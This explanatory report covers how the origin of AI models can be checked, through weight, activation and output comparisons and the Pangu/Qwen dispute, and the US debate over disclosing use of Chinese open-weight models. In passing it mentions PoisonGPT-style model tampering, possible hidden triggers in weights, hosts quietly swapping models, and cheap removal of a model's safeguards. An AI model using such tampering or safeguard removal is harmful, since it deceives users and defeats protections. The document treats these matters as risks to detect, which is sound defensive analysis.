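The guidelines exempt models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, however much compute went into them. Cursor might argue that Composer 2 is exempt because it isn't a general-purpose model, and Sanger said that it couldn't write poems or help with taxes. But the guidelines' examples are models that only transcribe speech or play chess. It's doubtful that a model that started from K2.5's weights, plans projects and answers questions in ordinary language would qualify.

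The European Commission's *General FAQ* limits a modifier's documentation to the changes and the new training data, so Cursor wouldn't have to document Moonshot's work if it became a provider. The FAQ also says that the guidelines aren't legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Commission itself calls compute an imperfect proxy. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commission's research centre, proposes measuring the change in behaviour directly, by comparing two models' abilities or their answers to the same questions. This could detect the distilled model's new reasoning and the refusals in the quantized R1 1776, neither of which needed much compute. But someone would have to choose the questions, and R1 and R1 1776 would look almost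 identical on a set that covered only mathematics and coding.

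## How a model's origin can be checked

The European compute test relies on a company knowing which model it started from and admitting it. Cursor did so within hours, after a leaked identifier had pointed to Kimi. When a developer stays silent or gives a false account, the evidence outsiders can find depends on their access. Anyone can read the developer's statements. People who have both models' weights can compare them directly, while people who can only use a model through a service have to compare its answers with the other model's.

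### Model cards and signed files

Most of what users know about a model's origin comes from its model card, the description that its developer publishes with the weights. On Hugging Face, the card has a field for the starting model, which the site uses to draw a "model tree" showing which models were derived from which. The tree lists 11 fine-tuned versions of R1 1776, all of them models whose uploaders named it in that field. It omits any model whose uploader left the field empty and reproduces any false entry.

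Entries about a model's origin are sometimes false. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) mentions Llama3-V as an example of developers passing off someone else's model as their own. Llama3-V came from the public model MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

A digital signature proves who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. The publisher's software computes a short code, called a hash, from each of the model's files and signs the list of hashes. A file's hash changes if anyone alters the file, so users can check a downloaded model by recomputing the hashes and comparing them with the signed list. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced an open-source tool for this in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. It handles models of any size and format, and can also check that the signature belongs to a particular identity (Sigstore, *Taming the Wild West of ML*).

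Google (2023) recommended signing models as a defence against attacks like PoisonGPT, in which researchers altered a model to state a falsehood and uploaded it under a name resembling the original developer's. With signing, such a model would either fail the signature check or be traceable to whoever signed it. Google added that a signature can't verify everything about a model, and also proposed a record of how the developer built it. CoSAI, an industry coalition, works towards tamper-proof records of this kind in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025).

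A record like that could name the starting model, and nobody could quietly change the entry later, but the developer could still have entered a false name. If Cursor had signed Composer 2's files, the signature would have proved that they came from Cursor but would not have shown any link to Kimi.

### Comparing weights

A downloaded model comes with a tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, and a file that describes the model's design, such as the number and width of its layers. A match in both is weak evidence that one model derives from another, because developers often adopt published designs and train their own weights. For example, Kimi K2's design closely resembles DeepSeek-V3's, but Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, found no significant relationship between the weights of K2 and DeepSeek-V3-Base. Composer 2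 descends from K2 and R1 descends from DeepSeek-V3-Base, so Composer 2 and R1 probably share no weights either.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for shared weights that relies on how training begins. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small computing units, and the developer gives them random weights before training. Unit 5 of one model is therefore not expected to resemble unit 5 of another that began with different random weights. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves each in its place, so unit 5 of a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 5 of the model it was derived from.

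The test takes the same layer from both models and measures how similar each unit in one is to every unit in the other. It then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. If $\pi(i)$ is the position of unit $i$'s partner and $h$ is the number of units, the test computes a rank correlation:

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h}(\pi(i) - i)^2}{h(h^2 - 1)}$$

Suppose a layer had only four units. If every unit's partner is in the same position, the sum is 0 and $r = 1$. If units 3 and 4 have swapped partners, the sum is 2 and $r = 0.8$. The last step gives a p-value, the chance of a correlation at least this high if the pairing were random. A perfect match would occur by chance one time in 24 with four units, which is weak evidence, and one time in 3.6 million with ten units.

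Zhu and colleagues tested every pair among 21 models that share the Llama 2 design, 12 of them fine-tuned from Llama 2 and nine trained independently. Of the 210 pairs, 69 were related, and the test gave extremely small p-values for all 69. For an unrelated pair, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the false alarm rate equals the chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.001, the expected number of false alarms among the 141 unrelated pairs is 0.14.

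The result also holds after much further training. One of the related models was Llemma, whose developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used in its original training. Perplexity's retraining of R1 was probably thousands of times smaller, so it should have left the match with R1 almost perfect.

The basic test requires both models to have the same design. Zhu and colleagues built a second version without that requirement, though it doesn't give exact p-values. With it, they identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

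Zhang and Goldstein's method can also handle a changed tokenizer. It compares the numbers each model uses to represent the tokens that both vocabularies share. To test it, they gave a small Qwen model a new tokenizer, discarded its old token representations and trained it further. The method found no significant link to the original after 1.6 billion tokens of training, but after 3.3 billion it found one with a p-value of about $10^{-4750}$. The new representations had adapted to the layers that came from Qwen.

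Such a p-value is evidence only about whether two models began from unrelated random weights. It doesn't show which model came first, or whether both derive from a third. R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1 would test as closely related, although neither derives from the other. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that their method can't yet reconstruct a family tree, so investigators also need release dates and other records.

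### Comparing activations

Other methods run the same text through both models and compare the activations. A common measure is CKA, which ranges from 0 to 1 and can compare models of different sizes. But models trained separately often process text in similar ways, and *FNF* (2026) found high CKA scores even for clearly unrelated models.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, REEF, a method that uses CKA, gave Mistral-7B nearly the same similarity score with an unrelated model, Yi-1.5-6B (0.83), as with one of its own derived models (0.85). *SELF* (2025) reports that REEF's scores for unrelated models also varied widely depending on the test texts.

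Similar training data can also mislead these comparisons. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) tested existing methods on two unrelated models, each trained further on either children's stories or computer code. It concludes that these methods mostly detected how similar the training texts were, rather than which model descended from which. The paper's own method identified the right descendants in both cases.

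Zhang and Goldstein tested their weight comparison in a similar way. They trained four small models, one for each combination of two sets of random starting weights and two datasets. Only the models that shared starting weights tested as related, regardless of which dataset they were trained on.

### Comparing outputs

A company that offers a model only as a service doesn't reveal the model's weights, so a tester can examine only its replies. Sometimes an unusual piece of knowledge reveals the model's origin. In the Llama3-V case, according to Zhang and Goldstein, investigators asked the model about rare inscriptions on ancient Chinese oracle bones, which MiniCPM's developers had included in their training data.

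Most models contain no such convenient clue. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a general test that measures how often two models choose the same next token. The tester sends both models $T$ random pieces of text, leaving out those with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to". If $f(x_j)$ is the suspected starting model's next token for text $x_j$ and $g(x_j)$ is the suspect's, their agreement is

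$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[f(x_j) = g(x_j)]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the tokens match and 0 if they don't. Unrelated models also agree on many tokens, so the tester needs a baseline. This comes from control models, which resemble the suspected starting model in purpose and ability but have no part in the suspect's history.

Take some invented numbers. On 1,000 texts, the suspect agrees with an unrelated control model 480 times and with the suspected starting model 620 times. The average rate is 0.55, and the gap in standard errors is

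$$z = \frac{0.62 - 0.48}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.55 \times 0.45 / 1000}} \approx 6.3$$

If the tester knew from much larger samples that unrelated models agree exactly 48% of the time, only the count of 620 would be uncertain, and the gap would be about nine standard errors. Chance is a very unlikely explanation in either case. The suspected starting model has to agree significantly more often than every control model, and the test adjusts its thresholds for the number of comparisons.

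But a statistically significant result can still mislead if the control models are poorly chosen. Suppose the suspect writes code and the control model is a general chatbot. Two coding models from different companies may have trained on the same public code, and could easily agree on 620 tokens without sharing any weights. If the tester adds a second, unrelated coding model and it agrees with the suspect on 610, the gap shrinks to about half a standard error, and the evidence of descent disappears. A control model that derives from the suspected starting model causes the opposite error. It will agree with the suspect nearly as often as the starting model does, which hides a real link.

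Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, in one group with 1 to 4 billion weights each and another with fewer than 1 billion each. Precision is the share of reported links that were real, and recall is the share of real links that the method found.

| Texts per model | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
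|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Using more texts reveals more real links but slightly lowers precision, because the test also starts to detect small similarities between models with no common origin. The control models affect precision much more. When the researchers used only four randomly chosen control models, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which were a more varied group that included medical and coding models.

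Most models in these collections had a starting model to find, so precision would also be lower in a search where few suspects descended from the candidate. Precision was close to 100% when the tester named one suspected starting model in advance.

The test works with the kinds of fine-tuning that people commonly do and share. The derived model agreed most with its true starting model in 93% of cases among the larger models and 89% among the smaller ones. However, Nikolić and colleagues warn that heavy training on large and varied data could erase the resemblance, and the method has no result comparable to Zhu and colleagues' for 750 billion tokens. Their largest models were also far smaller than R1 or Kimi K2.5.

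Commercial services are harder to test because hidden instructions and filters can change the replies. *Stemma* (2026), a more recent output test, accounts for this by counting two services as related if their underlying models are related, even when the companies run them with different settings. It assumes that the tester knows the suspected starting model's full token probabilities but sees only text from the model being tested. This would suit an open-weight starting model such as K2.5, which a tester can run privately.

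With any of these methods, a developer who wants to hide a model's origin can weaken the evidence on purpose.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The model has 72 billion weights but, as a mixture-of-experts model, uses only some of them for each token. Huawei presented it as trained from scratch on its own Ascend chips. Four days after the release, a group called HonestAGI claimed that the model was upcycled from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. In upcycling, a developer copies a smaller model's weights into a larger mixture-of-experts design and continues training.

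The group's paper, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, compares attention matrices, the tables of weights that control how a model relates tokens to one another. Each layer has four. For each kind of matrix, the method computes the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the weights in every layer, then correlates the two models' values across all $L$ layers:

$$\rho = \text{corr}\big((\sigma^A_1, \dots, \sigma^A_L),\ (\sigma^B_1, \dots, \sigma^B_L)\big)$$

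For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The method also found close matches in several cases where the developers had disclosed the starting model, including a Qwen mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller one.

Other evidence supported the same conclusion. zhangxinyue (2025) reports that Huawei's published code contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". After the group's original page disappeared, the GitHub user sweetsky123 (2025) reposted its summary in *LLM-Fingerprint*, along with further comparisons. These showed similar patterns in the attention biases of Pangu and Qwen. Attention biases are extra weights that the early Qwen generations had and most other open models had dropped.

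Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, in The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). The lab acknowledged that some of its code followed open-source practice and said it had properly labelled and licensed those parts, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. Alibaba had not commented when VOI published *Huawei Denies Model AI Pangu Plagiarizing Alibaba's Qwen*.

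The denial explains the copyright notice reasonably well, because a developer can reuse the code that runs a model without reusing its weights. It could also explain why Pangu has attention biases at all. It explains less well why the biases' values follow the same pattern across the layers, since separate training would have set them separately.

The main technical objection, which zhangxinyue also reports, is that standard deviations can't settle whether two models are related. They reduce each matrix of millions of weights to a single number. Suppose the values in three layers are 0.010, 0.020 and 0.030 for one model and 0.021, 0.039 and 0.060 for another. The correlation is 0.999, but it shows only that both sets of values rise steadily, which might also happen in two models trained separately with similar methods. Zhu and colleagues' test is much stricter, because thousands of individual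 units have to match.

Yoon and colleagues don't report how often their method wrongly links unrelated models. Zhang and Goldstein later tested it on a public benchmark, where it found 99.2% of related pairs with a false-positive rate of 1%. This is good evidence that the method usually works. But the benchmark contains no upcycled models, and Yoon's group accused Huawei of upcycling.

The group also conceded that some other models overlap in two of the four matrices, V and O. Those two matrices gave Pangu's highest correlations, so the average of 0.927 makes the match look more unusual than it is. The other two correlations, 0.867 and 0.928, are still well above the usual range, though different Qwen models reached 0.9.

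Another weakness is circular reasoning. The paper presents the match as proof that its fingerprint survives training on 13 trillion tokens, the amount Huawei reported for Pangu. The match proves this only if Pangu started from Qwen, which is the point in dispute. The paper's confirmed cases involved changes such as fine-tuning and upcycling, but the paper doesn't show that any included nearly as much further training.

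So many separate resemblances are hard to explain as coincidence, and they make a link to Qwen plausible. They aren't enough to calculate how probable that link is, partly because similar training methods could produce several of them at once. Zhang and Goldstein still list Pangu as a model of unclear origin in the February 2026 version of their paper.

### Distillation and permission

The Pangu paper treats descent from Qwen as evidence of plagiarism and copyright violation, but these are three separate claims. Qwen2.5-14B is an open-weight model, so whether Huawei would have needed permission to build on it depends on its licence, which the paper doesn't examine. If Huawei did start from Qwen, its claim to have trained Pangu from scratch would be false even if the licence allowed that use.

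A weight comparison can't detect distillation. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its teacher if the two began from different random weights. Their test should therefore link DeepSeek's 70B distilled model to Llama and not to R1, although the model learned its reasoning from R1's answers. An output test might link it to R1, because training on another model's answers makes a model's own answers more like them. For the same reason, a high agreement rate doesn't show whether a model was built from R1's weights or only trained on its answers.

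Developers can make distillation easier to detect by marking a teacher model's answers before releasing them. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a way to alter the answers so that they leave a statistical trace in any student model trained on them. The researchers fine-tuned students on marked answers to school mathematics problems, and could tell them from other students more reliably than with an older marking scheme. The method can't detect distillation from answers released without the marks.

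## What users are told and what they can rely on

Few users will test a model's origin, so they rely on what companies tell them. Several companies may stand between a user and the starting model. Suppose a student uses a study app that answers questions with R1 1776. DeepSeek trained R1, and Perplexity retrained it. A hosting company rounded the weights to 8 bits and runs them on its own computers. The student deals only with the app, whose maker adds instructions and passes on the student's questions.

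### The companies between a user and R1

| Company | What the student takes on trust | What someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, the original developer | How it trained R1, and that nobody planted a hidden trigger | How the published weights respond to any question a tester thinks of |
| Perplexity, the modifier | What the unpublished training answers contained and who or what wrote them | Descent from R1, by comparing weights, and the behaviour of the downloadable version |
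| The host | That it runs R1 1776, changes nothing except the rounding and adds no filter | The service's answers, by comparing them with those of a private copy |
| The app's maker | Which model answers each question, and under what instructions | The app's settings, if the company opens them to an auditor |

The checks get harder the closer they are to the student. DeepSeek and Perplexity published files, so anyone can download them and compute their hashes. The host sends only text, so it could publish the correct hash for R1 1776 and still run something else, such as a smaller model that costs less. Some processors can produce a signed record of the software they have loaded. That would be better evidence, but only if the record covers the weights and somebody checks it.

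An app may also use several models at once. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it uses a limited number of Chinese ones. Customers can't tell from this statement which model wrote a particular reply, or whether "overwhelmingly" refers to the number of models, the number of requests or the money spent.

### Origin, behaviour and served version

The student in the example relies on three claims: that Perplexity made the model from R1, that the model behaves as Perplexity's tests found, and that the copy answering the questions is the version Perplexity tested. Any of these can be false while the others are true. Cursor published test scores for Composer 2 but didn't name the model it was built from. Perplexity named R1 and tested its model, but for a time its service ran a quantized version that the tests hadn't covered.

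A tester with a private 16-bit copy can check the served version by sending the service sensitive questions that the private copy always answers. If the service refuses a share $p$ of such questions, the chance of seeing at least one refusal in $n$ questions is

$$P(\text{detected}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each question has a probability $p = 0.1$ of revealing the alteration, 29 questions give a 95% chance of detection. If the host uses the altered copy for only one request in five, perhaps at busy times, $p$ falls to 0.02 and the tester needs 149 questions for the same chance. A clean result also applies only to the time of the test, because the host can change the model at any time without telling anyone.

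If the service answers 500 questions about Chinese history accurately in a direct test, a user who cares about that subject has less need to know where the model came from. The model's origin matters more for anything the test didn't cover.

### How widely companies use Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report by their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar. According to the Select Committee's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the inquiry covered where Chinese open-weight models come from, how they are trained and how companies acquire them. The case studies were Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker, Anysphere.

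The committees found that American companies use these models widely and that much of the use is hard to track. Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads from the leading site for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog post based on roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages. But downloads are a poor measure of use. Airbnb's assistant, which runs on a customised version of Alibaba's Qwen, handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, and a single download could supply the weights for all of them. A hobbyist can download a model and never run it.

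Spending is also a poor guide to whether a company uses Chinese models. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one. But DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. None of that spending, at least $125,000 in total, would appear in a Chinese company's sales figures.

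Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is, and the committees call the examples illustrative. They also wrote to companies whose use was already partly public, so a company that says nothing and whose traffic nobody intercepts wouldn't come to their attention this way. Their first letter to Anysphere came in April, a month after a developer had found the Kimi identifier in Composer 2's traffic. The Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that their letter to DoorDash cited a post by its co-founder Andy Fang about giving simpler work to Kimi K2.6.

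Reuters reported in September that even the federal government had used a Chinese model, from Alibaba, to help people search proposed regulations on a public website.

### The committees' evidence on security

The committees combine several kinds of risk, and knowing a model's origin would help with only some of them.

One risk is that user data could reach China. The committees accept that running a model on American computers, as Airbnb does, substantially reduces this risk. For a customer worried about privacy, where the computers are and who operates them matter more than the nationality of the model's developer.

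A model could also behave badly in ways that ordinary tests miss. The committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. CrowdStrike reported this effect for R1, though on limited evidence. A buyer would need to know a product's starting model to look for this effect.

The committees also worry about what attackers can do with the weights. In September, an American AI developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits by itself. According to Bot Mutiny, the report found that removing the model's safeguards cost an estimated $4,400 and reduced refusal rates from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. This is strong evidence that safeguards offer little protection once a developer has published the weights of a capable model. The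 evidence has little to do with a customer service assistant built on Qwen, and a notice on Airbnb's website wouldn't hinder anyone who downloaded Zhipu's model to attack a bank.

If retraining that costs a few thousand dollars can remove most of a model's refusals, safety results for the original model are weak evidence of the safety of a version that someone else has retrained.

Prokerala reports that a July tender for a Chinese military cyber training facility required DeepSeek's model, and that a separate military project called for models from four Chinese developers. The committees point out that major American companies use some of the same model families. But armies and food delivery companies also use the same operating systems. Although the tenders show that the models are useful to the Chinese military, they don't show that the copies in American products are unsafe.

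The foreword compares the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen write that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products", so it is harder to trace than a radio on a mast. They are right about that, but replacing a model looks easier than the comparison implies. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but said it could switch to alternatives for most of its other uses almost immediately.

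### What the committees recommend

One group of the report's 12 recommendations has the heading "Know What Is Running". *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes two proposals that fit this heading closely: a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials". The second resembles the lists software companies make of a program's components. When someone finds a flaw in a component, customers can search the lists to see which products contain it.

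For Composer 2, such a list would have named Kimi K2.5 and Cursor's own training. A buyer who later learned of a flaw in K2.5 would then have known to ask Cursor about it. To be useful, a list has to give the exact model and version, because a label like "Chinese model" wouldn't help someone find every product that contains K2.5.

Someone also has to check the bill of materials. Outsiders could compare the weights of an open model like R1 1776 with those of its listed starting model. They can't do this for Composer 2, because Cursor hasn't published the weights. An auditor or regulator would need access to them, or would have to rely on Cursor's internal records.

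The chairmen also recommend systematic evaluation of Chinese models and an American programme to develop open-weight alternatives. They would bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Such a bar would make it much more important to define when a model descended from a Chinese one counts as Chinese-developed. A federal contractor whose programmers use Composer 2, for example, would need to know whether the bar applies when an American company did most of the training.

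### The argument over bans

Proposals to restrict Chinese models predate the inquiry. A bipartisan bill introduced in June 2025 sought to ban Chinese AI from federal agencies (Tang, 2025). According to MeriTalk, it would also have required a federal council to keep an up-to-date database of AI developed in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The debate widened in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, writes that the release "compressed a year’s worth of unresolved AI policy debate into a single news cycle". According to the Washington Examiner opinion article *China blows past America on AI*, the White House and Congress were considering several proposals to ban or severely limit such models, and Silicon Valley overwhelmingly opposed them. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, reports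 that Moonshot put the weights online on 27 July, with tools for running the model efficiently.

Releasing the models made a ban harder to enforce because anyone could then copy the files. A government could still forbid companies to use them, but, like the committees, it would have difficulty finding out which companies were using them.

Some of the July debate was about how Moonshot had built its models. On 22 July, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy said that Moonshot may have run a covert platform to distil American models on a large scale, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions for such conduct. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the American plans had no factual or legal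 basis. The accusation, if true, is a reason to penalise Moonshot, but Cursor's customers can't use it to judge whether Composer 2 is safe to use.

The chairmen took a more moderate position in their July letter to DoorDash. They acknowledged that Chinese models can offer lower costs, more customisation and an alternative to a few closed suppliers, and called for "appropriately tailored safeguards" in sensitive uses. Slashdot, quoting CNBC, noted that some government departments had banned Chinese models but American companies were free to use them.

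Beijing could also limit the supply. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping's July speech called for both openness and "security and controllability", and argues that China hasn't decided how to balance them. If China stopped new releases, American companies could keep the models they had already downloaded but would get no successors.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which passed a House subcommittee on 1 September, would direct the Department of Commerce to support the use of American open models (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). Under the bill, the risks of Chinese models would also be publicised (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). Later that month, four senators from both parties proposed that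 the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026).

### The administration's disclosure plan

Two days before the House report came out, Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering a measure short of a ban. Three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Jerusalem Post carried the story on 18 November as *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. It wasn't clear whether the idea had much support in the administration or would lead to a formal rule.

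The disclosure plan was meant to discourage the use of Chinese models while avoiding restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), calls it a "name and shame" campaign. Moolenaar welcomed the plan and said that risks remain even when a company runs a Chinese model on its own computers. The Chinese embassy said that politicising trade and technology would hold back AI and serve nobody's interests.

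On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The group argued that companies across many industries benefit from these models, partly through lower costs.

### Reasons to disclose the country of origin

A country label is easy to understand, and for unmodified models it carries real information about political censorship. Suppose that Chinese models refuse 45% of political questions and Western models 1.5%, the midpoints of the ranges in Pan and Xu's study, and that 41% of apps use a Chinese model, borrowing the download figure for illustration. A user who knows nothing about an app's model should then expect it to refuse

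$$0.41 \times 45\% + 0.59 \times 1.5\% \approx 19\%$$

of such questions. With a label, that estimate rises to 45% or falls to 1.5%. This would be useful to, for example, a history teacher choosing between two study apps.

Hidden triggers are a more general reason to consider a model's origin. A tester can't try every possible phrase, so a buyer has to judge partly by who could have planted a trigger and what they might gain. The Chinese government has an interest in American networks and power over the country's developers. The same reasoning applies to a Chinese hospital choosing an American model. It justifies caution in sensitive uses even without proof that any developer has planted a trigger.

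Customers may also have their own reasons to avoid a model because of its origin. An organisation of Uyghur exiles might refuse to depend on a Chinese model however well it performed, much as some people avoid products from a country whose government they oppose. Disclosing a model's origin lets customers decide for themselves whether to use it, which a ban would prevent.

Composer 2's launch showed that customers can't rely on voluntary disclosure for this information. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American research institute, told Smalley that companies will always put security second if they can save money at the start. Harvey was open about Kimi K3, but that doesn't help other companies' customers.

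### Reasons against a country label

A model's country of origin predicts less about its answers once someone has retrained it. R1 and R1 1776 would probably get the same country-of-origin label, although they respond very differently to questions about Chinese politics. Thomson Reuters, which owns Reuters, also uses Qwen. A spokesperson said the company had "substantially retrained" the model to meet its standards for safety, accuracy and neutrality, and that it runs entirely on the company's own infrastructure. Published test results for the retrained version would help readers judge the claim about retraining.

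American models have their own restrictions and slants, so a customer would also be wrong to assume that a model without a Chinese label is neutral.

It is also hard to decide which models should carry the label. *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026) cites a Hugging Face report that some large American releases build on Chinese models or use other material from Chinese labs. It gives the example of Inkling, a 952-billion-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines. A rule that covered only weights would miss an American model trained on a Chinese model's answers. If the rule also covered outputs, and the committees are right that Chinese developers copied American models, those Chinese models would count as partly American.

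The Reuters account supports the objection about shaming, because the stated aim is to discourage use. A notice designed for that purpose may not help anyone understand a product, and it could even make companies less open. Suppose two companies use Kimi and only one admits it. If customers leave the honest company, others learn to stay silent. The government has few ways to catch them because self-hosted models leave little public trace. Applying the same rule to every starting model, whatever its country, would weaken this effect because nearly every company would have something to list.

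Companies that use Chinese models mostly defend them on cost and performance. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has called Qwen "fast and cheap", and the company said its customer service agent cut the average time to resolve a case from nearly three hours to six seconds. The heads of the crypto company Coinbase and the AI start-up Lindy have also praised the savings. DoorDash told CNBC that it supports American leadership in AI and would explain to the committees how it uses models safely. These statements explain why companies choose the models, but they don't give customers information about how a particular model behaves.

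Chinese commentators quoted in the Global Times, a newspaper published by the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, object mainly to the motive behind the inquiry. Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies said American politicians use national security as a pretext to protect leading American AI companies. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance, called the inquiry interference in normal commercial decisions and warned of higher costs for companies and consumers. Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, expects companies to put performance and cost ahead of geopolitics, partly because Chinese developers offer models in so many sizes.

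The point about cost deserves weight because even the committees concede that American developers offer no alternative with the same mix of price, performance and flexibility. Li also noted that companies can host the models themselves, which resolves the worry about data but doesn't remove the restrictions built into a model. Even if the motive is protectionist, customers may have good reasons to want the information.

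### Three kinds of disclosure for R1 1776

The student with the study app could receive a country label, a full lineage record or published test results. The table compares how each would help.

| Question | Country label | Lineage record | Published test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the model come from? | China, with no model named | DeepSeek's R1, retrained by Perplexity | No information |
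| Does it avoid questions about Tiananmen? | Wrongly suggests that it probably does | Shows that Perplexity trained it not to | A measured rate for the version and languages tested |
| What shaped its new answers? | No information | The source of the training answers, if Perplexity disclosed it | Errors or slant, if the tests looked for them |
| Is the served copy the tested one? | No information | Shows a mismatch, if the host records the precision | Yes, if the testers used the service itself |
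| Could it contain a trigger from R1? | A hint that it might | Yes, because it kept R1's weights | Can reveal a trigger but can't rule one out |

The label could also mislead in the other direction. Perplexity is an American company, and it named the model after the year of American independence. If the rule based the label on the company that released the model, the student would see an American label and have no hint that the model was made from R1.

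A lineage record would be most useful to specialists. A researcher who discovered a flaw in R1 could use the record to find R1 1776 and the models others built from it. The student would learn little from the name DeepSeek-V3-Base. The record would also omit the source of Perplexity's training answers unless the rule required the company to disclose it.

Test results are the most direct answer to the student's question, though a single figure can mislead. "No censorship in 10,030 questions" is accurate for *R1dacted*'s English test, but it would give too much confidence to a student who writes in Chinese or whose app uses an 8-bit copy of the model. The result needs to come with the test's language and date, the model's numerical precision, and the name of whoever ran the test.

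A short notice could combine the most useful parts, as in this example with invented details: "This app uses R1 1776, which Perplexity made from DeepSeek's R1. [Host name] has run it with 8-bit weights since 3 March. On 10 March, an outside tester asked this service 500 sensitive questions in Chinese, and it refused 12." The student could then see that the app usually answers but sometimes refuses. The host would have to update the notice whenever it changed the model.
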